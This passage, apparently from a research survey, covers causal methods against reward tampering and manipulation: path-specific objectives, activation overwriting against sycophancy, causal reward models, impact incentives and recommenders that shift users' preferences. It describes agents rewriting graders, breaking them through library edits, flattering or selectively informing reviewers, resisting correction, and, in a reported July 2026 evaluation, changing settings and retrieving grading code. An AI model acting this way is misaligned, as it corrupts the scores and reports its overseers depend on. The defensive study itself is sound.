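Their method involves no training. It runs the model on a copy of the prompt with the pressure removed and the evidence left in, and records the activity in layers 24 to 27 of the model's 28 at the point where it settles on an answer. It then runs the original prompt and overwrites the same layers with the recorded values. The report thus takes the value it would have had without the pressure, much as a path-specific objective sets a grader to the value it would have had under a default action. The table compares the method with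 several alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B, scoring each by how often the model resisted pressure and how often it updated correctly on evidence.

| Method | Resists pressure | Updates on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Adding a fixed "steering" signal to the model's activity | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuning only to resist | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Overwriting from a second run | 1.00 | 1.00 |
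| A trained module that needs no second run | 0.73 | 0.97 |

Fine-tuning the model to resist pressure trained it never to change its answer. The perfect scores came from a method that replaces most of what the last layers contain with the results of a run without the pressure, so they are less impressive than they look. Giving the model the cleaned prompt and using its answer would presumably work about as well. Yang and Yeung call the result an upper bound, and the method depends on someone being able to delete the pressure without changing the evidence, which is hard if one sentence contains both. The module that works without a cleaned prompt resists pressure much less well.

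The method carried over to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Without it, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave in to insistent users 58% to 90% of the time, and with it they never did. When a user pushed a wrong option but the prompt also contained a reliable correction, the method raised the share of correct updates from 0.62 to 0.84 for Qwen, from 0.57 to 0.68 for Mistral and from 0.73 to 0.87 for Llama. Resistance was only 0.33 to 0.38 when the overwriting values came from a different question, so the content of the second run matters.

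### Causal reward models

Other researchers use causal graphs to repair the reward model itself. Developers commonly train such a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train a language model. If people tend to prefer long answers, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model then learns to pad its answers.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward model's internal description of an answer into two parts. One is meant to contain what makes people prefer the answer, and the other is meant to contain irrelevant features such as length or flattery. Only the first part feeds into the reward, which cuts the path from irrelevant features to the reward. To keep useful information out of the second part, Yang and colleagues train a separate predictor to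 guess people's preferences from it, while adjusting the reward model to make the predictor fail. The developer doesn't have to name the irrelevant features in advance. In their tests on mathematics and dialogue, the reward models were more accurate and less sensitive to length and flattery, and language models trained with them did better.

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, correct a reward model without retraining it. Theirs scores each step of a mathematical argument, and a search program keeps the best-scoring arguments. In one example, it gave 0.973 out of 1 to a step requiring a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. Song and colleagues look inside the model for features that are more active when it overrates a wrong step. If $X$ is the argument, $Y$ its score and $Z$ such a feature, the corrected score is

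$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z=z]\,P(Z=z).$$

This method averages the scores the argument would get with and without the feature, often with equal weights. They report fewer overrated steps and more correct final answers on two standard math problem sets. In their causal graphs, Yang and colleagues treat style as a mediator between the answer and its score, while Song and colleagues treat it as a common cause of both.

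In either graph, the cut path lies inside the reward model, so the agent's own routes to reward are unchanged. If the agent can edit the program that runs the reward model, it can give itself any score, even if length no longer affects how the model scores answers. Path-specific objectives cut the path through the grader, but this won't discourage padding, because a padded answer raises the reward through the answer itself, which is the permitted path.

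### How far one objective covers the older methods

Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval, counterfactual reward, uninfluenceable learning and current-reward-function optimisation as different ways of choosing the value imposed on the delicate state. They also include Taylor's objective for ignoring one channel of influence, recommenders that rely on a frozen model of users' tastes, and context swapping, which moves agents between environments during training. This description is broadly fair, because all the methods try to avoid scoring an action with a process that the action has altered. But Farquhar and colleagues' own objective also guarantees that the agent has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state, while several of the older methods lack this guarantee.

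Current-reward-function optimisation corresponds to holding the delicate state fixed only in the version that ignores time inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent has a path to reward through its future reward function and its own later actions, so it may resist correction. Farquhar and colleagues' summary doesn't distinguish the two versions, so a developer who relied on it could build an agent that refuses upgrades.

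Counterfactual reward fits the "policy baseline", which forecasts the delicate state under a trusted default policy. That forecast restarts from the actual state at every decision, whereas Everitt and colleagues imagine the agent following the safe policy from the beginning. The counterfactual agent also keeps an incentive to make its actual reward function more informative. Direct learning fits less well because it has no reward function in the world for the designer to replace with a default one.

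Decoupled approval fits this pattern least well. Farquhar and colleagues classify it as a policy baseline whose default policy is the agent's own, sampled separately. But they also advise that the imposed value should not depend on the policy in training, because the usual convergence proofs fail if it does. Uesato and colleagues still prove that their version of Q-learning converges, assuming that corruption adds the same amount to all feedback. Decoupled approval also needs no simulator, because the corruption in its feedback comes from an action the agent really took.

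The later methods have different origins. Opryshko and colleagues present MCVL as a version of current utility optimisation. Farquhar also led the work on path-specific objectives, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues don't present MONA as a case of them. They make the narrower claim that the recommender with frozen user preferences is a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment. MONA doesn't require a designer to say which parts of the world are delicate. It cuts both good and bad paths through the future, and relies on the overseer to restore the good ones, one action at a time.

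## Why influence remains after the incentive is gone

In the coding example, an agent trained on the path-specific objective picks the library edit because it gains 6 points through the code, while the fix gains 5 and rewriting the grader gains 0. The edit also breaks the real grader, which now reports 10 for any program, even though the agent gains nothing from this.

The agent breaks the grader unintentionally, but it will do so every time it meets this task because the library edit is always its best action. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained on their objective may systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect. A trainer with a clean copy of the grader can keep the training scores accurate, but the damage still affects others who rely on the broken grader, such as a reviewer who reads its reports.

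### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis includes a paper with Langlois, van Merwijk, Legg and Everitt, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, which defines a concept for this situation. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable $W$, relative to a baseline policy $\pi'$, if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W^{\pi},\, W^{\pi'})\big] > c.$$

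Here $W^{\pi}$ is the value of $W$ under the policy $\pi$, $\delta$ measures the distance between two values, and $c$ is a threshold that the modeller chooses. In other words, an agent can't do its job as well as possible without moving $W$ away from where the baseline policy would have left it, whether or not moving $W$ helps with the job.

Suppose the baseline is to do nothing, and the distance is 1 if the grader's state differs from what it would be under the baseline and 0 if it doesn't. The only optimal policy under the path-specific objective is to edit the library, which gives a distance of 1. The agent therefore has an impact incentive on the grader for any threshold below 1, although it has no instrumental control incentive on it.

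The two concepts also have different graph tests. Instrumental control requires a directed path from the decision through $W$ to the reward. A diagram admits an impact incentive if the decision has a directed path to $W$ and a directed path to the reward, even if no path leads from $W$ to the reward. Any variable that meets the first condition also meets the second. The path from the decision to the reward is necessary because without it every policy is optimal, including the baseline policy, which has a distance of zero from itself.

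The result of the test depends on which graph is used. The cut graph that defines the path-specific objective has no arrow from the action to the grader, so the test would rule out any impact on the grader. That is correct for the imagined grader in the simulator but wrong for the real one. A better diagram has a node for each. Of the two graders, only the real one has an arrow from the action, and only the imagined one has an arrow to the training score. In this diagram, the real grader meets the condition for impact but not the condition for instrumental control.

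As with instrumental control, passing the graph test means only that some set of equations would produce the incentive. The table shows both incentives over the real grader for several versions of the coding example.

| Training score | Available actions | Best action | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | Fix, rewrite, library edit | Rewrite or library edit | Yes | Yes |
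| Path-specific | Fix, rewrite, library edit | Library edit | No | Yes |
| Path-specific | Fix, rewrite | Fix | No | No |
| Reported score | All of these, plus hard-coding | Rewrite, library edit or hard-coding | No | No |

In the last row, hard-coding is an optimal policy that doesn't change the grader, so the impact incentive and the instrumental control incentive both disappear. But the agent may still choose to rewrite the grader.

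Carey also shows that whether an influence counts as a side effect can depend on how one models the agent. A Q-learning program, for example, estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole program as an agent that seeks reward, that agent has an instrumental control incentive over the next state of its environment. If the modeller treats only the part that picks the action as the agent, its effect on the next state is a side effect. The program behaves the same way under both models, and any harm it causes may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

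### A recommender that changes its users

A news recommender can raise its click rate by learning what its users like or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system will do the second. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the system behaves as if it didn't. For instance, a system that learns only from its immediate results doesn't learn that today's recommendation will make tomorrow's user more predictable.

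Population-based training may expose such an incentive. Developers train many copies of a system side by side and periodically replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy may optimise only for immediate reward, but the selection favours copies whose earlier actions happened to make their users easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues first demonstrated this in a game that an agent plays against its own past. Defecting earns the agent half a point more now than cooperating, but loses it a full point at the next step. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always did, but agents from large populations with frequent selection often cooperated. Even without selection, in 10 of 30 runs, a simple Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future reward learned to cooperate most of the time, though only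 after Krueger and colleagues had given it a particular starting state and memory. Such an agent tends to repeat its actions, so it mostly cooperates just after cooperating, when the reward is higher, and it attributes the benefit of the last action to the present one.

Context swapping, a proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment more rewarding, the next learner there gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the first. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, except that groups of ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

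The recommendation simulation is less abstract. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user of type $x$ arrives, the recommender puts an article of type $\hat y$ at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. Two quantities then change:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + \alpha_1 W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + \alpha_2.$$

The first is the loyalty of that type of user, which determines how often such users come back. Loyalty rises if they were interested in the top article. The second is their interest in that type of article, which always rises, because people tend to believe and like what they have seen before. The simulator then rescales the user type's ten interests so that their squares add up to 1. Krueger and colleagues set $\alpha_1$ to 0.03 and $\alpha_2$ to 0.003.

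These small steps add up. A type of user who is equally interested in all ten topics starts with a weight of 0.32 on each. If the recommender shows such users the same topic 100 times, the weight on that topic rises to about 0.56 and the others fall to about 0.28. After 1,000 times, the weight on that topic is about 0.997 and the others are about 0.02. The weights change in this way whatever the recommender's reason for choosing the topic.

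Krueger and colleagues trained groups of 20 small neural networks to predict users' clicks, with and without selection every ten steps, and repeated this 20 times. Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, those trained with selection caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it, so greater accuracy doesn't explain all of selection's effect.

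Context swapping failed here. It slowed learning when there was no selection, and with selection it did not significantly affect the rate or extent of the change. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the 20 groups of users become less alike over time and a recommender that suits one group may not suit the next.

### The same simulation with a path-specific score

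Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with their own objective. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a recommender may try to earn loyalty by serving users well but should not try to change what users like. They kept the 10 user types, 10 article types and 20 environments, trained for 2,000 steps and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

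The change they made was small. Each network still learned from real clicks, but the score that decided which networks to copy no longer used the real interests. It used one of three substitutes:

- **Fixed state:** the interests that users had at the start.
- **State baseline:** interests in which each type's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.
- **Policy baseline:** the interests that users would have developed if the recommender had chosen articles at random.

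A network therefore got no credit during selection for having made its users more predictable. The table gives the results, which Farquhar and colleagues present as curves and descriptions without stating the size of the differences.

| Method | Change in users' interests | Accuracy | Change in loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | Reference level | Reference level | Reference level |
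| Any of the three substitutes | Smaller by the end of training | About the same | About the same |
| Context swapping | Smaller at first, larger in the end | Higher in the end | About the same |
| Random recommendations | Some change remains | – | – |

The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. All three added less than 15% to the training time, largely because the trainers could compute the substitute interests directly from the simulator's exact rule for how interests change. A company with real users would have to estimate that rule first.

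The experiment supports the claim that removing an incentive reduces influence, and it does so without blocking the route through loyalty that the designers wanted to keep. Some influence remains because an accurate recommender repeatedly shows people their favourite topics, and in this simulation repetition changes their interests. Adjusting the selection score cannot remove this part of the change without making the recommender less accurate.

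Context swapping, which moves the networks between environments, also failed to stop them from changing users. It slowed their learning, so they changed users less at first, but it eventually made them more accurate, so they changed users more. Farquhar and colleagues describe the incentive as weakened but not removed. With 20 environments and a move at every step, a network returns to the same users after 20 steps, and if it has survived the two rounds of selection in between, it can benefit from the changes it made.

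The change under random recommendations calls for caution because Farquhar and colleagues measured it by the angle between users' starting and present interests, which grows whether those interests narrow or broaden. Under the simulation's rule, random articles add equally to every interest, so on average they make uneven interests more even, while an accurate recommender makes them less even. The two changes could be the same size, even though many people would welcome one and worry about the other.

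### Stability

Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with the distinction computer engineers draw between safety and security. A safe system withstands ordinary use, while a secure one also withstands attack. Path-specific objectives are meant for systems that are safe but not secure, because they remove the agent's incentive to attack and so make it behave like an ordinary user.

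One example is enough to show that a state is unstable. The library edit shows that the coding agent's grader is unstable. The simulated readers are a less clear case, because calling them unstable implies that the change in their interests is bad, and Farquhar and colleagues say they don't really know what desirable behaviour would be for users' preferences.

Proving that a state is stable is much harder. If deliberate action can harm the state, some sequence of actions harms it, and an agent might take those same actions for another reason. So no manipulable state is stable under all possible behaviour. A designer can at most show that harmful sequences are rare among those an agent is likely to take, which is an empirical claim and a matter of degree.

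Testing the state with random actions also doesn't show how a trained agent will affect it, because a trained agent's actions aren't random. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting articles, given what he already believes, are also the ones that would radicalise him. A random selection would seldom include them, but a recommender trained only to interest him would find them quickly. Cases like this are behind Armstrong and Gorman's objection that an agent can systematically shift a variable without an incentive to control it. A better test, which Farquhar and colleagues suggest, is to train a path-specific agent that has no incentive over the state and observe how it affects the state.

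The paper suggests that a system might be stable if engineers can isolate it, as with a reward program, or if it already withstands pressure from many competing sides, as people's political views do. The case for isolation is more convincing because engineers can bring it about. If they move the grader to a separate machine with its own libraries, editing a library on the original machine no longer breaks it. The case for political views is more doubtful. People may hold steady when they hear many competing views, but a recommender that supplies most of what someone reads can change which views that person sees.

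In earlier experiments with more stable settings, agents without a reason to tamper seldom did. These experiments used an apple-collecting world to test decoupled approval and a camera grid to test MONA, and in both, tampering was mostly a separate activity that did nothing for the task. In the recommender and library edit examples, the same action is both useful and harmful, so an agent may still take it without any incentive to cause the harm.

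The same requirement applies to decoupled approval, current-reward-function optimisation and the other methods that remove an incentive to influence part of the world. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the earlier work had not acknowledged this requirement.

### Measuring and penalising the shift

If the influence itself is the problem, a designer can try to measure it and train against it, as impact measures do.

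*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for predicting, before deployment, how a new recommender would change its users. A neural network is trained on records of what users saw and what they chose. It infers a user's present preferences from past choices and predicts the next choice. Feeding its predictions back in as if they were real choices simulates how the user would develop under the new recommender. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, but not about how preferences change.

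The next step is to decide which changes to discourage. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good and bad changes. They pick two reference points that they consider fairly safe, which are the user's initial preferences $u_0$ and the preferences $u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}$ that the user would have developed with random recommendations. If $x_t$ is the item the user picks at time $t$ and $u_t$ is the user's actual preferences, the recommender maximises the expected total of

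$$x_t^\top u_t + x_t^\top u_0 + x_t^\top u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}.$$

The first term is engagement, or how much the user values the item now. The other two are how much the same user would have valued it with each set of reference preferences. Carroll and colleagues define the distance from a reference as engagement minus the corresponding term, so the sum of the three terms equals three times engagement minus the two distances.

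Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose real preferences they could look up. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, with all users starting near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly around 80 and 270 degrees, which makes them easier to engage, especially around 270. This gives recommenders an incentive to shift users' preferences. The researchers compared "myopic" recommenders, which maximise immediate results, with recommenders that plan ahead using reinforcement learning. The table gives total scores averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

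| Score | Myopic | Planning ahead | Myopic, penalised | Planning ahead, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value by preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty got the most engagement, but by the end it was giving people things their former selves would on balance have disliked. The penalty reversed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%.

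The myopic recommender most clearly shows influence as a side effect. It optimises only immediate engagement, so it doesn't plan to change users' preferences. It still shifted them in the same direction as the planner did, though less far, and its recommendations were worth only about a third as much by users' initial preferences as by their current ones. The penalised planner did much better, so in this simulation, penalising the shift prevented influence that optimising only immediate engagement did not.

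The sum in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained on that sum. Carroll and colleagues also plotted users' preferences over time, and the preferences stayed closer to the two reference points.

With real users, nobody can look up the true preferences, so both training and evaluation would have to rely on the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues also tried this, a penalised planner trained entirely in the learned model had a true sum of 15.52, almost as good as 16.05, while an unpenalised one had 3.36. The model's estimates ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalised planner at 7.17, more than twice its true sum. For the unpenalised planner in the table above, the estimated value by the preferences under random recommendations was 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. The model thus overestimated the recommenders that the evaluation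 was meant to catch, and a designer who set a pass mark might approve one of them.

An easier way to measure influence is to give one group of users the new recommender and another group the baseline, then compare the two groups. Carey notes that an experiment can measure the distance between the two groups' distributions, whereas the distance in the definition of an impact incentive compares the same person under two policies. The easier measure can miss a great deal. If there were equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users, and the recommender moved every one of them to the other side, the overall distribution would stay the same.

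Like other impact measures, this penalty brings back an incentive to influence the delicate state, here the user's preferences. Two of the three terms use reference preferences to value an item, but the user picks that item using his actual preferences. The recommender can therefore score better by keeping him inclined to pick what his former self would have liked. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they don't want a system that actively keeps people's preferences static, and they include the random-recommendation term partly because preferences also change naturally.

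In one example, Bob rates conspiracy content at −100, but at +100 once he becomes a conspiracy theorist. His reward function is influenceable, meaning that a system's actions can change the standard by which he judges its later actions. Suppose that he rates other content at 0, and that with random recommendations he would stay out of conspiracy theories or recover from them.

If Bob isn't a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system has no incentive to convert him. After conversion, each piece of conspiracy content would score +100 by his actual preferences, −100 by his initial ones and −100 by those he would have had with random recommendations, for a total of −100. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts serving him, his initial preferences also favour the content. Even after the point when he would have recovered under random recommendations, the total is 100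 + 100 − 100 = +100, so the system keeps showing it to him. To prevent this, the designer would have to give the preferences he would have had with random recommendations more than twice the weight of each of the other two, which amounts to deciding that the recovered Bob's preferences are the ones that should count.

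## How the choice of paths becomes arbitrary

Choosing which version of Bob's preferences should count is a moral judgement, and a designer makes similar judgements when she draws the graph and decides which paths to permit. Rewriting a grader is an easy case, because the grader is a separate file that the agent should not edit. But when a route to reward passes through a person, adding a single node to the graph can change whether the same behaviour counts as honest work or tampering.

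### A note to the reviewer

Suppose a human reviewer scores a coding agent's work from 0 to 10. The code contains a strange-looking line that she mistakes for a bug, so she gives the work a 5. The agent can send her a note. A plain explanation of the line adds 2 points, and flattery adds 3. A friendly explanation adds 2 points for what it explains and 1 for its charm.

In the simplest graph, the note affects the score through a single node, the reviewer's opinion. For each note, the table shows how much of the gain over sending no note counts under each of three choices of path.

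| Note | Reported score | Opinion permitted | Opinion cut | Only evidence permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain explanation | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Flattery | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly explanation | 8 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If the designer permits the path through the reviewer's opinion, flattery gains the agent more points than a plain explanation. If she cuts that path, no note gains any points, and an agent that incurs any penalty for writing will not correct the reviewer's mistake. The last column requires a finer graph, in which the node for the reviewer's opinion is split into "evidence understood" and "liking for the agent", and only the path through evidence is open. Both explanations then gain 2 points and flattery gains none.

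The finer graph is useful only if someone can measure its two nodes separately. The reviewer reports one number, and a score of 8 for the friendly explanation fits any division of the 3-point gain. The designer could have a program rewrite the note in flat language and show it to a second reviewer who has the same standards and doesn't know where the note came from. If this reviewer gives the code 7, evidence accounts for 2 of the 3 points. But the program must remove the charm without removing any information, and a sentence such as "I used the faster method you suggested last week" is both informative and flattering. Yang and Yeung's method of separating evidence from pressure has the same limitation.

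### How finely to divide the variables

When Koen Holtman redrew the graph of the weapons game, he remarked that a modeller can always replace a path through a node with a single arrow, or do the reverse, and get equivalent predictions. He concluded that the number of nodes on a path reflects the model's level of abstraction, not a fact about the world. But the number of nodes affects which paths a designer can cut, because a designer can't cut the path through liking if the graph has no node for it.

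Scientists can safely merge variables when the resulting model has a property that Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) call causal consistency. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, they explain it with a bird trained to peck at anything red. Changing an object from crimson to cyan has the same effect on the bird as changing it from scarlet to turquoise, so a model that contains only "red" and "blue" loses no information about what makes the bird peck.

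The reviewer's opinion passes this test because a one-point rise in opinion adds one point to the score, whether an explanation or flattery caused it. A single node for opinion is therefore enough to predict the score. The test thus allows the designer to merge the effects of explanation and flattery, even though these are what she most wants to keep apart.

Dividing variables also has no natural stopping point. Suppose the agent's note lists nine tests that the code passes and omits the one it fails. Every statement is true, and the score rises through "evidence understood". To exclude this gain, the designer must divide the evidence again, into a fair picture of the code and a selective one. Each division needs another judgement and another measurement. If she continues long enough, the only permitted node will be what a fully informed reviewer would think of the code. If she could measure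 that, she could reward it directly, as with the hard-coded answers.

Farquhar and colleagues made such a choice in their recommender experiment when they left the path through users' loyalty open. A recommender that brought people back through habit instead of good service would also raise loyalty. Designers who objected to that would have to divide loyalty into satisfaction and habit, which are about as hard to tell apart as evidence and liking.

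### Edges that belong to two routes

Suppose the reviewer reads more carefully when she likes the agent. The finer graph then needs an arrow from liking to evidence understood, and a flattering remark can raise the score by helping her understand the code. A plain explanation also affects the score through the arrow from evidence to score, so cutting that arrow would remove the explanation's effect too. The designer can avoid this by cutting the arrow from liking to evidence instead, but it isn't obvious that the designer should, because careful reading makes the score more accurate and some people would call the remark ordinary courtesy.

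Cancelling an influence is an alternative to cutting an edge. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, developed a method of this kind for algorithms that make decisions about people. Applied to the note, it would have the designer compute the score $R$ from measurements of evidence understood, $E$, and liking, $L$:

$$E = \beta L + \text{other causes}, \qquad R = \lambda_E E + \lambda_L L.$$

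An intervention that raises liking by one point changes the score by $\lambda_L + \lambda_E\beta$. The designer can make this change zero by setting $\lambda_L = -\lambda_E\beta$. If a point of liking adds half a point of understanding, and a point of understanding adds one to the score, she subtracts half a point from the score for each point of liking. This method leaves the shared edge in place, but she has to measure liking, and the method treats the benefit of careful reading as illegitimate.

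Sometimes no choice of edges can separate the permitted paths from the forbidden ones. Suppose an agent takes notes from a customer's private records and from public documents, then uses the notes to write a reply to the customer and a report for publication. It earns reward for both. The private records may influence the reply, and the public documents may influence the report, but the private records must not influence the report. Each of the four edges into and out of the notes lies on a permitted path, so Pearl's construction, which switches whole edges on or off, can't remove the forbidden path without also removing a permitted one.

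A definition that lists permitted paths one by one can express this choice. But the notes would then need one value for the reply and another for the report, which makes them a recanting witness. The practical remedy is for the agent to keep two sets of notes, which changes the system as well as the graph.

### Paths whose status changes

Suppose an agent's code is correct on all ten tests, but a bug makes the grader reject three of the answers. The agent can raise its score from 7 to 10 either by repairing the bug or by rewriting the grader to accept everything. Both acts raise the score through the same arrows in the causal diagram, but the designer would welcome the repair and object to the rewrite.

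She could permit the path through the grader only in certain circumstances, such as when someone has asked the agent to repair the grader. The agent might then have a reason to create those circumstances, by reporting a bug that doesn't exist or persuading someone to give it the job. To prevent this, she would also have to cut the path from the agent's actions to the permission. Even then, the permission would cover bad repairs as well as good ones.

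Alternatively, the agent could propose a repair and let a maintainer decide whether to install it, as many software teams already do with changes to shared code. But if the agent's reward rises when the maintainer accepts, the path to reward passes through her opinion of the proposal, and the agent may flatter her as it might flatter the reviewer.

A cleaner solution is to make the repair a separate task and have a different program or person judge the result. The grader file then counts as the agent's work in the repair task and as delicate state in every other task. Whether a file is delicate therefore depends on the task, so a designer can't label the parts of a computer system once and reuse the labels for every task.

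### College admissions

Algorithmic fairness researchers have argued for longer about which causal paths are legitimate. Their standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reports that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap disappeared, and women were sometimes accepted at slightly higher rates. Women were more likely than men to apply to departments with few places for the number of applicants.

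The usual graph has a direct arrow from gender to admission and a second path that goes through choice of department. Kilbertus and colleagues call department choice a "resolving variable" if gender influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if some directed path from gender reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. So only the direct arrow counts against the university if department choice is resolving, but both paths count if it isn't.

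Nabi and Shpitser (2018) instead judged the paths. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises their approach as defining discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute along certain causal pathways but not others. Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) applies the idea to individuals. A decision is fair to a woman if she would have received the same one had her gender been different along the unfair paths only. Nabi and Shpitser's system had to average over every variable that gender affects through an unfair path, which discards information about the applicant. Correcting those variables instead can keep more of that information.

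*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) works out the correction under both views of the department path. Let $a$ be the applicant's gender, $\bar a$ the other gender and $d$ a number describing her department. If the department path is fair, the system replaces $a$ with $\bar a$ in the direct arrow and leaves $d$ alone. If the path is unfair, it also replaces $d$ with

$$d - \theta\, a + \theta\, \bar a,$$

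where $\theta$ is the effect of gender on $d$.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a prediction can depend on this choice. Let $a$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let $d$ measure how competitive a department is. Suppose women apply to departments that are one step more competitive on average ($\theta = 1$), each step lowers the chance of admission by 9 percentage points, and gender has no direct effect on admission. For a woman who applied to a department at level 4, the system uses level 4 if the path is fair and level 3 if it is unfair. Her predicted chance of admission is 9 points higher if the path is unfair, a difference equal to the overall gap at Berkeley, even though the data and equations are the same in both cases.

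People usually call the path fair because applicants choose their departments. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) accepts the higher rejection rate for women if applicants control that choice, and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) says this view assumes free will. Neither the graph nor the admissions data can establish that assumption. If teachers had steered women away from certain subjects, the arrow from gender to department would look the same. A modeller could add a node for steering and cut the path through it, but would then have to measure how much of each woman's choice steering explained.

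*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes an admissions committee that might accept the influence of race through college preparation but reject a path through test scores that reflects access to coaching or cultural bias in the tests. If good preparation also raises test scores, the edge from score to decision belongs to both a legitimate and an illegitimate path. Ignoring the scores would then remove some real evidence of preparation along with the bias.

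Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that, even when people agree on the resolving variables, no criterion based only on observed data can always detect unresolved discrimination. Two different graphs can produce the same data, with unresolved discrimination in one and not in the other. The designer of a coding agent has an advantage here because engineers built most of the system and can run experiments on it, but she still has to decide which paths are acceptable.

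### Whether the graph already contains the verdict

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the graph itself, because they think changing one arrow can change what the variables mean. They compare sex with religion. Going to Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, but someone could draw them as effects of being Catholic and then ask for the direct effect of being Catholic with them held fixed. Similarly, they argue, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what sex means as a social status, not a separate effect of it.

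They also argue that the paths a modeller sets aside may explain why the remaining path is wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational or unkind. This would be the familiar kind of discrimination only if earlobes also affected how society treated people, for example in which subjects it encouraged them to study. A modeller who excuses the path through department choice and condemns only the direct path therefore leaves out much of what makes the direct path objectionable.

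On this view, a modeller who draws sex and department choice as separate nodes has already taken a moral position. *Normative commitments, causal structure, and policy disagreement* (Statham, 2018) similarly argues that, in the debate over alternative energy, people's moral commitments affect more than their judgements about which event caused which.

Some defenders of causal models respond by changing what the model treats as the cause. Greiner and Rubin use the perception of race instead of race itself, and Weinberger uses signals of race, such as the names on job applications. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) builds on Greiner and Rubin's proposal and asks modellers to specify what change they have in mind and when it happens. Mossé and colleagues doubt that these moves are enough, because people's perception of race is tied to their perception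 of names and schools.

Mossé and colleagues prefer two models, one containing race and the other containing the many attributes that make it up, such as ancestry, appearance and social position. An explicit rule states which combinations of attributes correspond to which race. Arrows within each model have to be separable, but race and its components don't have to be separable from each other. Most of the moral assumptions go into the rule, where critics can see and dispute them. In Kilbertus's later *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), deliberate judgements about which influences are fair are likewise an explicit and central part of the method.

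However, people can state an assumption precisely and still disagree about it. Mossé and colleagues discuss a US Supreme Court case about a gay man whose employer fired him for his sexual orientation. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. The judges disagreed about which comparison mattered, even though both were clear.

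Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection has little force for a coding agent's grader, because an engineer can replace the grader without changing the code. It has much more force for the reviewer. If the agent's last twenty notes were accurate, she will probably trust the next one. Her trust is a sound inference from evidence, but it is also part of what it means for her to like working with the agent. Anyone who draws a graph with separate nodes for evidence and liking has to divide this trust between them, and more data about the reviewer won't show how to divide it.

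### Two acts from July 2026

OpenAI reported that agents in its July 2026 evaluations changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The path criterion treats the two acts differently.

An agent that changes the settings takes an unintended path to reward. If a setting determines how the evaluation converts work into a score, the path bypasses the work. Changing some settings, such as a time limit, could also raise the score by allowing the agent to produce a better answer. The designer can exclude both kinds of gain by cutting the arrow from the agent's actions to the settings.

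An agent can retrieve the grading code and use it to write an answer that suits the grader, without changing how the grader scores answers. Suppose the agent would have scored 6 without the code and scores 9 with it. In a graph with nodes only for the submitted answer and the grader, all 3 extra points come through the answer, which is the permitted path.

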